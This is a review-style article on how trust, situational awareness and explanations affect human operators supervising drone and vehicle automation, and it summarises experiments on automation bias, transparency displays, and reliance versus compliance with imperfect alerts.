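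The volunteers watched a simulated drone whose autopilot steered around obstacles. They clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre and ordered an emergency descent if the autopilot chose a path that would cause a collision. On one day the autopilot made 5 errors in 67 encounters, and on another it made 27. About every two minutes, the volunteers used a second screen to report what they had been thinking about, how much they trusted the system and how demanding the task felt.

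People trusted the more reliable autopilot more, with trust averaging 3.82 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for the less reliable one. Neither reliability nor reported trust had a detectable effect on how often people's minds wandered from the task. Mind wandering did increase over time, with thoughts unrelated to the task making up about 30 per cent of reports in the first ten minutes and 47 per cent in the last ten.

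Mind wandering also seemed to reduce people's engagement with the task. When volunteers reported unrelated thoughts, their pupils were slightly smaller, they blinked more often and they rated the task as less demanding. These signs are consistent with volunteers taking in less from the screen, but the experiment didn't test awareness directly.

The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. They were also novices who spent less than an hour with each autopilot, and having to acknowledge every manoeuvre may have kept them from becoming complacent. They caught most of the autopilot's errors in both conditions, but an orange circle on the screen warned them when the drone came too close to an obstacle.

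The amount of automation may affect awareness more than its reliability does. Gouraud and colleagues' 2017 review describes a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they didn't have to interact with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead, and this would hurt projection most directly. The drones were equally automated in both ONERA conditions, so comparing the two couldn't have revealed such an effect. An operator two hours into a quiet patrol may therefore lose awareness whether or not they trust the software.

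### Which way does the cause run?

Poor situational awareness may also lead to automation bias, rather than result from it. Suppose an operator finishes a long radio call and no longer knows where the drone is or why it has turned. The software offers a route home, and the operator accepts it because they may not have time to work out an alternative. Their awareness was poor before they relied on the software, and relying on it may even be the sensible choice.

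Gouraud and colleagues similarly suggest in the 2018 paper that people who misjudge the situation may leave a task to the automation despite its earlier errors. Their review also leaves open whether complacency causes mind wandering or the reverse. Each could lead to the other. An operator who skips a check may understand less of the situation, find it harder to question the next recommendation, and skip another check.

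Workload could also cause both problems. The 2017 review describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people without pilot training used a flight simulation. They detected more than 70 per cent of engine faults when they monitored the engines by hand. Detection fell substantially when automation monitored the engines while the participants handled two other tasks, but it did not fall when supervising the automation was their only job. On patrol, an operator might neglect the gauges and accept the software's advice simply because there is too much else to do.

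Workload can't explain everything, since Endsley and Kiris's participants had only one task and still lost awareness. Being removed from control may account for some of the loss by itself. Kaber and Endsley list complacency and loss of awareness as separate consequences of taking people out of the control loop. If that is correct, the two could rise and fall together without either causing the other.

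An experiment to separate these explanations would have to change operators' trust while keeping the software, its errors and the workload the same. Researchers could tell half the operators that the software had an excellent record and the other half that it had a patchy one, then freeze the simulation just before a fault and measure their awareness. To test whether lower awareness increases automation bias, they could hide part of the map for a minute and see whether operators became more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. The experiments described above changed the amount or reliability of the automation, and either change can affect awareness for reasons other than trust.

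### When awareness and trust rise together

People can trust automation highly and still be aware of their situation. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, argue that knowing more about the situation can make people trust automation more. Their evidence comes from a simulated car that kept its lane and speed by itself while thirty participants searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. Stopped vehicles sometimes appeared ahead, and participants had to steer around any in their own lane.

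Each person drove under three conditions. In one, the car gave no spoken message. In another, it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". In the third, it added either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| Message | Self-rated awareness | Self-rated trust | Share of time watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 27.8 | 18% |
| Announcement only | 8.2 | 30.6 | 12% |
| Announcement and advice | 8.9 | 31.3 | 12.5% |

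Drivers reported more awareness and more trust with the fullest message than with no message, although they watched the road less. This is possible because the message told them about the hazard, which they would otherwise have had to look for.

The results don't establish that awareness caused the trust. The announcement alone raised trust significantly without significantly raising awareness, so drivers may have just liked a car that warned them. Drivers also rated their own awareness, and part of the score reflects how much attention they felt they had available.

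None of the messages in the study was wrong. A driver who looks away because the car announces hazards is well informed only until the car misses one or says "No action needed" about a vehicle in the driver's own lane. The study shows that self-rated awareness can rise while people watch less, but it doesn't show how those drivers would cope with a missed hazard or a bad recommendation.

### Attention that automation frees

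Researchers who study the out-of-the-loop problem sometimes understate the case for automation. An operator who steers by hand has to concentrate on keeping the drone level and on course. If software steers, they can study the video, follow the weather and plan what to do if another aircraft appears. Their awareness should improve if they use the time that way.

An experiment by Kaber and Endsley provides some support. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, with ten different divisions of labour between student and computer. The experimenters froze some trials to ask SAGAT questions, and in others they handed control back to the student without warning for a minute at a time. Students let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked entirely by hand. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and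 workload*, which appears to report the same experiment, awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer chose which option to carry out.

However, the 2014 meta-analysis recorded that both workload and awareness rose with automation across the experiment as a whole, with taus of +0.80 and +0.60 respectively. Freed attention may explain why automating the choice of option helped, but it doesn't explain the overall rise in awareness well if the students felt busier.

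People also don't necessarily spend spare attention on the task. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others did not. Some found that workload was similar to manual driving, in which case the automation may have freed little attention.

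Automation can also raise awareness of one thing while lowering it for another. On the patrol, an operator who no longer steers may know much more about the people near the fence but much less about the radio link, which they have left to the software. AI support could likewise improve a drone operator's overall picture while making them less vigilant, because it supplies information they would otherwise have to seek out. A single awareness score might show an improvement until the link drops. To detect the loss, a researcher would have to ask separately about the functions the software handles, and include moments when the software's report is wrong.

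## Do explanations from a drone help operators notice its mistakes?

Whenever the drone leaves its route, the patrol software could show a reason, such as "Person detected by east fence, circling", next to the video frame that triggered the detection. The operator would know why the drone had turned and could check the reason against the live video.

The explanation comes from the same software as the mistake and can therefore contain the same error. If the software mistakes a loose tarpaulin for a person, its message will give a person as the reason for the drone's turn. Operators may find a clear reason with a picture attached harder to doubt than an unexplained turn. Explanations should work better for faults that the software has detected itself, such as a failed command to fly home. Researchers use the term "transparency" for showing operators an automated system's reasons, plans or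 uncertainty.

### A person who was not there

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested explanations using recordings of simulated search missions. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds and showed several drones on a map, with their video feeds alongside. When a drone changed its behaviour, a label beside its icon showed the cause and the response, for example that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. In some cases a larger box added details and the video frames that led to the decision.

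The viewers were 78 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) with no experience of operating drones, and seven people who did have experience, including pilots and developers. Each crowd worker watched one of five videos, chosen at random, so there were about 16 viewers per video. The experts watched all five. The researchers froze each video after an explanation had appeared and asked about the situation, following SAGAT. The crowd workers' multiple-choice answers varied a lot between videos:

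| Events in the video | Status questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One drone reports a person who is not there | 23% |
| One drone correctly reports mist | 62.5% |
| Two drones report events, one wrongly, with brief explanations | 39.5% |
| Two drones report events, one wrongly, with detailed explanations | 32% |
| Two drones report events, both correctly | 49% |

Despite their experience, five of the seven experts accepted the drone's report of a person who was not there. In the video with two events and brief explanations, all seven confirmed that one drone had found a real person, but only two noticed that the other drone was wrong about the mist.

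Most viewers of the false-person video do not seem to have ignored the evidence. They resemble the operator who looks at the tarpaulin and still believes the label. Among the crowd workers, 87.5 per cent knew what the drone was doing, and 81 per cent looked at its video feed or mentioned wanting to.

The experts did much better when a drone reported its own failure. In one video, a drone could not carry out its command to return home, and a blinking icon on the display signaled that it needed manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. However, this was a fault the software had detected.

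### Did the explanations cause the errors?

Every video in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study contained explanations, so the results don't establish their conclusion that explanations made automation bias worse. The viewers might have been fooled just as often by a drone that began to circle without giving a reason. Testing this would require a second group to watch the same drone make the same mistake without explanations. If, for example, 60 per cent of that group believed the false person was real and 80 per cent of the group with explanations did, the explanations would be a plausible cause of the difference.

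The researchers supported their conclusion with earlier work suggesting that explanations make people trust a system more, whether or not it is right. That may have happened here, but they did not measure trust.

The drop from 62.5 to 23 per cent is also hard to interpret because the two videos differed in more than whether the drone was right. One involved mist and the other an object on the ground that the software mistook for a person. Viewers of the second video had trouble making out the object. It drew ten of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects across all five videos, though only about 16 crowd workers watched it. Someone who can't tell what the object is has little basis for questioning the drone's report, so accepting it is less clearly a bias.

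The questions may also have widened the gap. They covered what had triggered the drone's decision, whether its speed and height had changed, and whether its action was justified. In the mist video, the label on the map gave the trigger and the changes in speed and height, so viewers could read several answers from it. In the false-person video, anyone who believed the drone would probably get both the trigger and the justification wrong. Accepting the error therefore counts as poor awareness in the score, an overlap that also weakens the meta-analysis of degrees of automation.

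The viewers also correctly reported about four details of the drones' behaviour and surroundings on average, whether or not the drones were right. This suggests that they were not simply taking in less when a drone was wrong. Their mistakes may have been mostly about the event itself.

The study is still decent evidence that people, including experienced ones, often accept a drone's mistaken report when it comes with an explanation. It doesn't show what effect the explanation had on their acceptance.

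### Reasons that an operator can check

Explanations helped in an Army experiment that included a group without them. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three missions, six of which were wrong recommendations. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered messages from a commander, some of which contained the information needed to spot a bad recommendation.

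Twenty participants received only the recommendation. Another twenty also received the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last twenty received the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment with 60 new participants. This time the map showed hazards on the proposed route as well as on the convoy's current route, where the first experiment had shown only the latter. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer and detailed how it had weighed each hazard.

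| Information given with the recommendation | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Experiment 1: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Experiment 1: reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |
| Experiment 2: none | 1.00 | 3.75 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 51.8 |
| Experiment 2: reason and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 52.0 |

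In the first experiment, participants who were given a reason accepted bad advice about two thirds less often than those who weren't. They rejected hardly any more good advice than the others, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. The reason probably helped by showing them what to check. An operator who reads "possible roadside bomb" can recall whether the commander has just reported that stretch of road clear, but one who reads "change of route recommended" has nothing in particular to look for. The simulation also paused while participants decided, which gave them time to check, whereas Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's viewers had to keep up with a moving display.

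The group that caught the most errors also reported the least trust. Its trust was statistically significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the age of the report, but the difference from the group with no reasons could easily be chance. This fits the idea that more critical operators catch more mistakes. But catching mistakes could equally have lowered their trust, because they filled in the questionnaire after the missions.

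The explanation that best helped participants catch errors did not give them the best general awareness. During the missions, participants answered questions about their surroundings, the reasons for their choices (comprehension) and the convoy's future safety (projection). Those who saw the age of the report scored best on noticing their surroundings, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that watching the surroundings drew their attention away from the route. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and projection scores improved slightly as the messages grew longer.

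In the second experiment, explanations made no significant difference to how many wrong recommendations people accepted. People given no explanations accepted only one wrong recommendation on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment, presumably because they could see for themselves what lay on the proposed route. But they also rejected nearly four of twelve good recommendations, compared with fewer than one in the first experiment, and their overall scores on the route task were slightly lower. Seeing more of the raw data seems to have made people more willing to overrule the software, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison calls for some caution because the two experiments used separate groups recruited at different times.

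### Displays that raise trust without testing it

Many studies of transparency don't test whether people catch errors. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) is a fairly typical example, though it involved a ground vehicle. Forty-five students monitored a simulated robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. One group's display showed the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. Another group also saw areas that affected the robot, such as rough ground or places where an enemy might be jamming its radio. A final group saw all of this plus predictions and an indication of how certain the information was.

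On one questionnaire, trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the middle group and fell slightly in the other two groups. Scores on a different trust questionnaire followed a similar pattern, but the difference between the groups was far from statistically significant. With only 15 people per group, the first result may not be reliable either.

The results on awareness are weaker than they first appear. A combined test of four questions that everyone had the information to answer found a significant difference between the groups, but their average scores were 78, 78 and 76 per cent, and no single question differed significantly. The large differences came from questions that people with the simplest display lacked the information to answer. Asked why the robot's resources had fallen, they scored 31 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for those who saw the surrounding areas. Boyce and colleagues sensibly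 left those questions out of the main comparison. People learn more from a display that contains the answer, but this doesn't show whether they would notice if the display were wrong, and the experiment did not measure wrong acceptances.

Other work on transparency is more encouraging. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2016) reports user testing in which greater transparency improved the joint performance of the human and the software, and people's trust became better calibrated. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) also reports that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, though letting them choose how much information to see brought no further gain. Jessie Chen worked on both Army experiments and the 2016 paper, so their findings are not entirely independent.

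### When the explanation is too long

An operator has to read an explanation before it can help, and reading takes attention away from the video. When Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed a first version of their display to 26 students, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. The researchers then moved the essentials into short labels on the map and kept the larger box for decisions in which the drone had low confidence.

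They then compared two of the five videos, each with two drones reporting events at the same time. When the explanations were brief, 64 per cent of crowd workers understood both events and what the drones did about them, compared with 48 per cent when the explanations were detailed. One expert complained, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone".

The direction of the result makes sense, but its size is very uncertain. Each video had about 16 viewers, so the gap amounts to two or three people, and the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 50 percentage points for brief explanations to a disadvantage of nearly 20. The figures are also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Only 25 per cent of people who watched the detailed version noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking, which was one of the two actions they supposedly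 had to understand.

Detailed explanations don't seem to have overloaded people, since the median workload rating was 84.5 with them and 86.0 with brief ones. Both ratings were well above the 66.0 and 72.5 for the single-event videos, so the number of simultaneous events probably affected workload more than the length of the text did. Only about 20 per cent of the crowd workers reported checking the video from both drones in the two-event missions, with either kind of explanation.

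Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put pictures in the detailed box so that people could check a detection without searching the screen, but a few viewers used them instead of the live video. A still frame is convenient, but it is evidence chosen by the software being checked, and it may not show that the supposed person never moves.

Wright and colleagues' first experiment may be a better example of overload, since adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit of giving a reason. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) separately analyzed eye movements from what appears to be the same experiment. It concluded that people who received no reasons were probably complacent, while those who received the most information were probably overwhelmed. If that is right, the same mistake had two causes, and telling the overwhelmed group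 to pay more attention would not have helped.

However, "overwhelmed" seems a strong word for the effect of one extra number. Participants who saw the age of the report described the task as, if anything, less rushed and less frustrating than those who saw only the reason. Their pupils and the number and length of their glances also showed no clear sign of extra mental effort, although only 12 people per group had complete eye data. Another explanation in the Army report is that the number was ambiguous. It is not obvious whether a four-hour-old warning of a bomb should count for less than a one-hour-old one, and participants who weren't sure may have left the decision to RoboLeader. If ambiguity was the problem, designers might need to lengthen the message to explain what the number means, rather than shorten it as they would to reduce overload.

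In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), adding information about uncertainty to the display also did not raise trust any further. The workload ratings suggested that people can benefit from transparency without feeling busier.

### Accepting good advice and resisting bad advice

A person who agrees with everything a system reports will accept its bad advice along with its good advice. To judge an explanation, researchers therefore need to measure how often people accept each. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, using software that looks for cyberattacks on drones, such as false signals or floods of traffic that block communication.

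In the study, 57 people with some knowledge of AI judged the same 20 alerts. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdict. Another could explore a dashboard with charts of the data behind the verdict. The third could question a chatbot, built on the language model Llama 3.1, which drew on the same evidence and replied in ordinary sentences. The software's stated confidence was deliberately unrelated to whether it was right, so participants had to examine the explanation itself.

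Participants recorded a judgement before and after using their interface, so the researchers could calculate two rates. Warranted reliance is how often participants switched to the software's answer when they were initially wrong and the software was right. Self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the software was wrong. Low self-reliance means unwarranted reliance on the software.

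| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Warranted reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation led to more correct decisions, but people with the chatbot, which could answer any question about the evidence, still scored only 71 per cent. The software was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so they would have scored 70 per cent by agreeing with it every time.

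The averages also give a rough idea of where the improvement came from. If each decision was a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the alert, the figures for agreement and correct decisions imply the following:

| Alerts accepted | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the software was right (of 14) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| When the software was wrong (of 6) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

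By this count, explanations led people to accept more of the correct alerts but did not help them reject the wrong ones. The number of wrong alerts they accepted stayed the same with the dashboard and rose slightly with the chatbot.

That doesn't fit well with the steep fall in self-reliance among dashboard users. But self-reliance was measured only on alerts that the person first judged correctly and the software got wrong. Each person had at most six of these, so one or two decisions could change their score a lot. The tests also compared all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain than the overall difference among the groups.

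The researchers suggest that the chatbot's smooth answers made its conclusions easier to accept without checking. They recommend requiring people to examine a particular chart before confirming a doubtful alert. The participants reviewed alerts after the event, with no drone in the air. It isn't clear whether operators during a flight would question a chatbot less because they were busy, or more because a mistake could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

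### A high trust rating is not good supervision

Participants reported nearly the same trust in the dashboard and the chatbot, with average ratings of 4.20 and 4.23, but self-reliance was 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the chatbot. A designer who looked only at the trust ratings would have missed this difference.

*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) relied on ratings of this kind. In a task that took about five minutes, seven people monitored a simulated drone on a disaster-response mission, with and without an AI assistant that interpreted the mission and suggested what to do. Participants rated their trust in the assistant at 4.64 out of 5, based on whether its support felt reliable and its behaviour predictable. With the assistant, their ratings of mental demand fell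 from 2.29 to 1.43 out of 5, and their ratings of effort and frustration fell by similar amounts.

Saha and colleagues describe these favorable results as preliminary. They did not measure what participants knew about the mission, whether they noticed errors or how they responded to wrong advice. An operator who checks every suggestion against the video and finds it correct might rate the assistant 4.64, but so might one who finds the suggestions clear and never looks at the video. The second operator would probably also report lower mental demand, because checking takes effort.

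Five minutes is also too short to learn whether an assistant deserves much trust. If it made a serious mistake once in every hundred suggestions, most people in a trial of this length would never see one, and their high ratings would accurately reflect what they had seen. To find out how well people supervised the assistant, the researchers would have to make it give some wrong advice and count how often people followed it. When Wright and colleagues did that in their first experiment with RoboLeader, the group with the lowest average trust followed bad advice least often.

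## Does distrust make drone operators watch the automation more closely?

Distrust can make operators watch the automation more closely, but it can also make them ignore its alerts. An operator who distrusts the battery monitor on the airfield patrol might read the gauges every minute in case the monitor has missed a fault. Another might hear its alert, assume it is false again and go on watching the video.

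In experiments, people tend to look at the raw data more when they know the automation misses faults. There is much less evidence that the trust people report predicts how closely they watch.

### Reliance and compliance

The distinction between reliance and compliance goes back to Joachim Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001). A patrol operator relies on the battery monitor when they don't check the gauge during a half-hour without alerts, and complies with it when they turn the drone for home as soon as an alert sounds.

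The designer of an alarm has to decide how much evidence of a fault should set it off. With a lower threshold, the alarm misses fewer faults but sounds more often when nothing is wrong. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, note that designers generally choose a low threshold.

Invented figures for the battery monitor show why the two kinds of error should have different effects. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every hundred ten-minute intervals:

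| Battery monitor | Chance of a fault while it is silent | Chance that an alert is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of faults, false alarm in 1 of 1,000 fault-free intervals | 1 in 9,900 | 91% |
| Catches 70% of faults, false alarm in 1 of 1,000 fault-free intervals | 1 in 330 | 88% |
| Catches 99% of faults, false alarm in 1 of 10 fault-free intervals | 1 in 8,900 | 9% |

When the monitor misses more faults, a fault while it is silent becomes about thirty times more likely, but an alert is about as reliable a sign of a fault as before. When it gives more false alarms, its alerts become nearly worthless, but operators can still take its silence as a good sign that nothing is wrong.

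The earlier formula for whether a check is worthwhile gives the same answer. Suppose a check would find 90 per cent of faults and the harm of a crash is 1,000 times the effort of a check. The expected benefit of checking during silence is then about 0.1 times the effort with the first and last monitors, and 2.7 times with the one that misses faults, so only the operator of that monitor has good reason to keep reading the gauges between alerts. Sensible operators should therefore rely less on automation that misses faults and comply less with automation that gives false alarms.

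In Meyer's experiment, students had to detect visual signals in a task resembling the control of a production plant, with help from a warning light or similar indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout.

### Watching a drone whose alerts miss faults

Wickens and colleagues measured where 39 student pilots looked while flying a simulated drone. Each pilot flew one practice leg and nine that counted. They had to reach a set of coordinates, circle the target there and use a camera to answer a question about it, such as which weapons were beside a building. On the way, they searched the camera view for small camouflaged targets on the ground. They also had to watch the gauges for system faults, and there were ten in all. If a pilot hadn't reported a fault within 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded.

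One group had no alerts to help with the gauges, and another had alerts that were always right. A third group's alerts included three false alarms and missed one of the ten faults. The last group's alerts missed three faults and included one false alarm. Wickens and colleagues describe both imperfect systems as 60 per cent reliable. They told pilots whether the alerts were perfect and, if not, which kind of error would be more common, but didn't give them the 60 per cent figure.

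| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the health gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the camera view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Ground targets detected | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Faults detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges under high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

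The figures for gaze and ground targets come from quiet stretches of flight. Workload was high when pilots were inspecting a target with the camera. The delay starts at the alert, or at the fault for pilots who had no alerts.

Pilots whose alerts were prone to miss faults looked at the gauges about three times as much as pilots with perfect alerts, as Meyer's distinction predicts. They also looked more than pilots with no alerts at all, which is harder to justify because the alerts still flagged seven of the ten faults and left fewer for the pilots to find themselves. Perhaps these pilots distrusted the alerts too much, or perhaps being told to expect missed faults made them think about faults more.

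False alarms instead made pilots slower to check the gauges. When an alert sounded during a busy period, pilots whose system gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots with no alerts took to look unprompted. Pilots whose system sometimes missed problems looked within four seconds of an alert, as quickly as those with perfect alerts. If the three false alarms were in addition to nine correct alerts, three quarters of the alerts that pilots were slow to check were genuine. Distrust of an alert can therefore delay the check that would show whether it is correct.

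False alarms also seem to have affected what pilots did between alerts. Pilots who got false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as those with perfect alerts, although the alerts missed only one fault in ten. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms caused a "general distrust" of the system, but they did not ask the pilots how much they trusted it. Some of the extra looks may also have been responses to the extra alerts.

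### Why the extra watching found no more faults

Under high workload, pilots whose alerts tended to miss faults detected 58 per cent of faults, compared with 92 per cent for pilots with no alerts. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the extra attention to the gauges did not improve fault detection.

The extra looking couldn't have raised anyone's score, because it occurred in quiet periods, when all four groups detected every fault. Pilots missed faults only in busy periods, and Wickens and colleagues don't report how pilots divided their gaze then. Pilots may have checked the gauges often while they had time, then relied on the alerts once they had to attend to the camera. If so, despite distrusting the alerts, they relied on them most when they were least able to catch a fault the alerts missed.

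That might also explain how flawed alerts could leave pilots worse off than no alerts. Pilots without alerts know that nothing else is monitoring the gauges and have to make time to check them even when busy, whereas pilots whose alerts usually work can put off the check.

In quiet periods, pilots whose alerts were prone to miss faults responded to faults in 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 7.2 seconds for pilots with no alerts. But the alerts announced most of the faults, so the faster responses don't show that closer watching helped.

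Wickens and colleagues also tried to estimate how long pilots spent checking an alert they doubted. Under high workload, the group with frequent false alarms responded to faults about 18 seconds later than the group with perfect alerts but looked at the gauges only 11.5 seconds later. They attribute the remaining roughly seven seconds to pilots studying the gauges before accepting that the fault was real. This is plausible, but the two sets of times don't fit together well. Pilots with no alerts reported faults after 11.5 seconds on average but supposedly took 19 seconds to look at the gauges, though they could hardly have reported a fault before seeing it. The averages probably cover different sets of faults, so subtracting them is risky.

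The experiment was also small. Most of the statistical tests used about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group. The differences in fault detection under high workload and in the delay before looking were still large enough to be convincing, but the fall in ground targets detected was not (p = 0.10). The finding that miss-prone alerts led to more watching than no alerts is fragile too. It was significant on what appears to have been a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would have given a p value of about 0.1. The gaze shares for the four displays add up to between 104 and 111 per cent, so they can only be approximate.

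### Do false alarms make people watch between alerts?

If reliance and compliance are separate, an operator who has heard too many false alarms should doubt the alerts but have no more reason than before to watch the gauges between them. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reaches roughly this conclusion, calling the two forms of dependence "relatively independent". In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. With unreliable aids, false alarms went with poorer handling of faults, while misses went with poorer performance on the other tasks.

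The same two researchers soon had doubts, which they published with a third colleague. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) write that false alarms in those experiments appeared to weaken reliance as well as compliance, but that the measures were too insensitive to establish this. They also mention a similar drone simulation in which the unreliable aid helped with the target search instead of the gauges. False alarms in that simulation disrupted the other tasks at least as much as misses did.

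A new experiment, designed to settle the question, used a simpler task with no drone. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting object on target. At the same time, they had to work out whether a gauge had left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately awkward, so reading it took some mental arithmetic. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

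One group's aid sounded for all 40 faults but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. Another group's aid sounded for only eight of the 40 faults and never gave a false alarm. Both aids were therefore right in 60 per cent of trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect, so those whose aid gave false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded.

False alarms apparently led students to divide their attention even while the aid was silent. Before any alert or fault in a trial, tracking error averaged 243 in the group whose aid gave false alarms, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect aid and 131 in the group with no aid. Because this error was measured before any alert sounded, the students are unlikely to have been just reacting to the noise. The error was 182 in the group whose aid missed faults, but the difference between 182 and 243 was not statistically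 significant.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. Frequent alerts may be disruptive in themselves. False alarms may also be easier to notice than misses, so people come to think of the whole system as error-prone instead of distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Or the students may have been reading the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more quickly.

Dixon and colleagues doubt that reading ahead explains much, because these students were slow to respond. They took 1.69 seconds after a genuine alert, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. But they also had to decide whether each alert was genuine, and might have been even slower without preparing. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so starting the arithmetic early would have made sense. Students could have done this without distrusting the aid's silence.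 On a patrol with one or two alerts a night, an operator would gain much less from preparing for the next one.

Closer watching helped students find faults in this experiment. Students whose aid was prone to misses failed to report only 5 per cent of the faults it missed, while students whose aid often gave false alarms accepted 35 per cent of those alarms as genuine. However, students with the miss-prone aid also reported a fault in 18 per cent of the trials in which the aid was rightly silent, compared with 7 per cent for students with the perfect aid.

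The measure d′ combines both kinds of mistake into one score for how well someone distinguishes faults from normal readings, with higher scores being better. The watchful group scored 2.61 and students with no aid scored 3.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The watchful group therefore did at best about as well as the unaided students at detecting faults, and they tracked the moving object less well.

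### When both kinds of error are equally noticeable

Since false alarms are easier to notice than misses, it is hard to tell whether they do more damage because of what they imply about the system or just because they stand out.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid was either perfect or 70 per cent reliable, and some of the unreliable versions were prone to false alarms and others to misses, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation about the same work. The researchers counted it as compliance when people agreed with a warning, and as reliance when they agreed with the aid when it gave no warning.

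Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount, and trust grew over the experiment only among people with the perfect aid. But people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Operators who distrust a system to the same degree can therefore differ in whether they doubt its warnings or expect it to miss problems.

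Yamani also reports a mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether one thing affects another by way of a third. Changes in trust helped explain the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. Reliance concerns what an operator does while the software signals no problem, so this result counts against the idea that distrust makes people check during quiet periods. They may have learned that this aid misses things and adjusted their decisions, with little influence from their general feeling about it.

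The result isn't decisive. The researchers changed the aid's errors instead of changing trust directly, so trust could be a proxy for something else, such as people's estimates of how often a warning was right. Agreement with the aid is also a crude measure of how closely operators watch it, because an operator who carefully checks every flight path and agrees that there is no danger counts as relying on the aid, just like one who never looked. Yamani also notes that error rates of about 30 per cent are unrealistically high.

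### Does the trust people report predict how closely they watch?

People who report less trust in automation may not look at the raw data more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's reported trust and their behavior, and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence.

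*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) gives the figures from an earlier version of the review. The average correlation between trust and dependence was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Some studies found a strong link, while others found that people who trusted the automation more used it slightly less.

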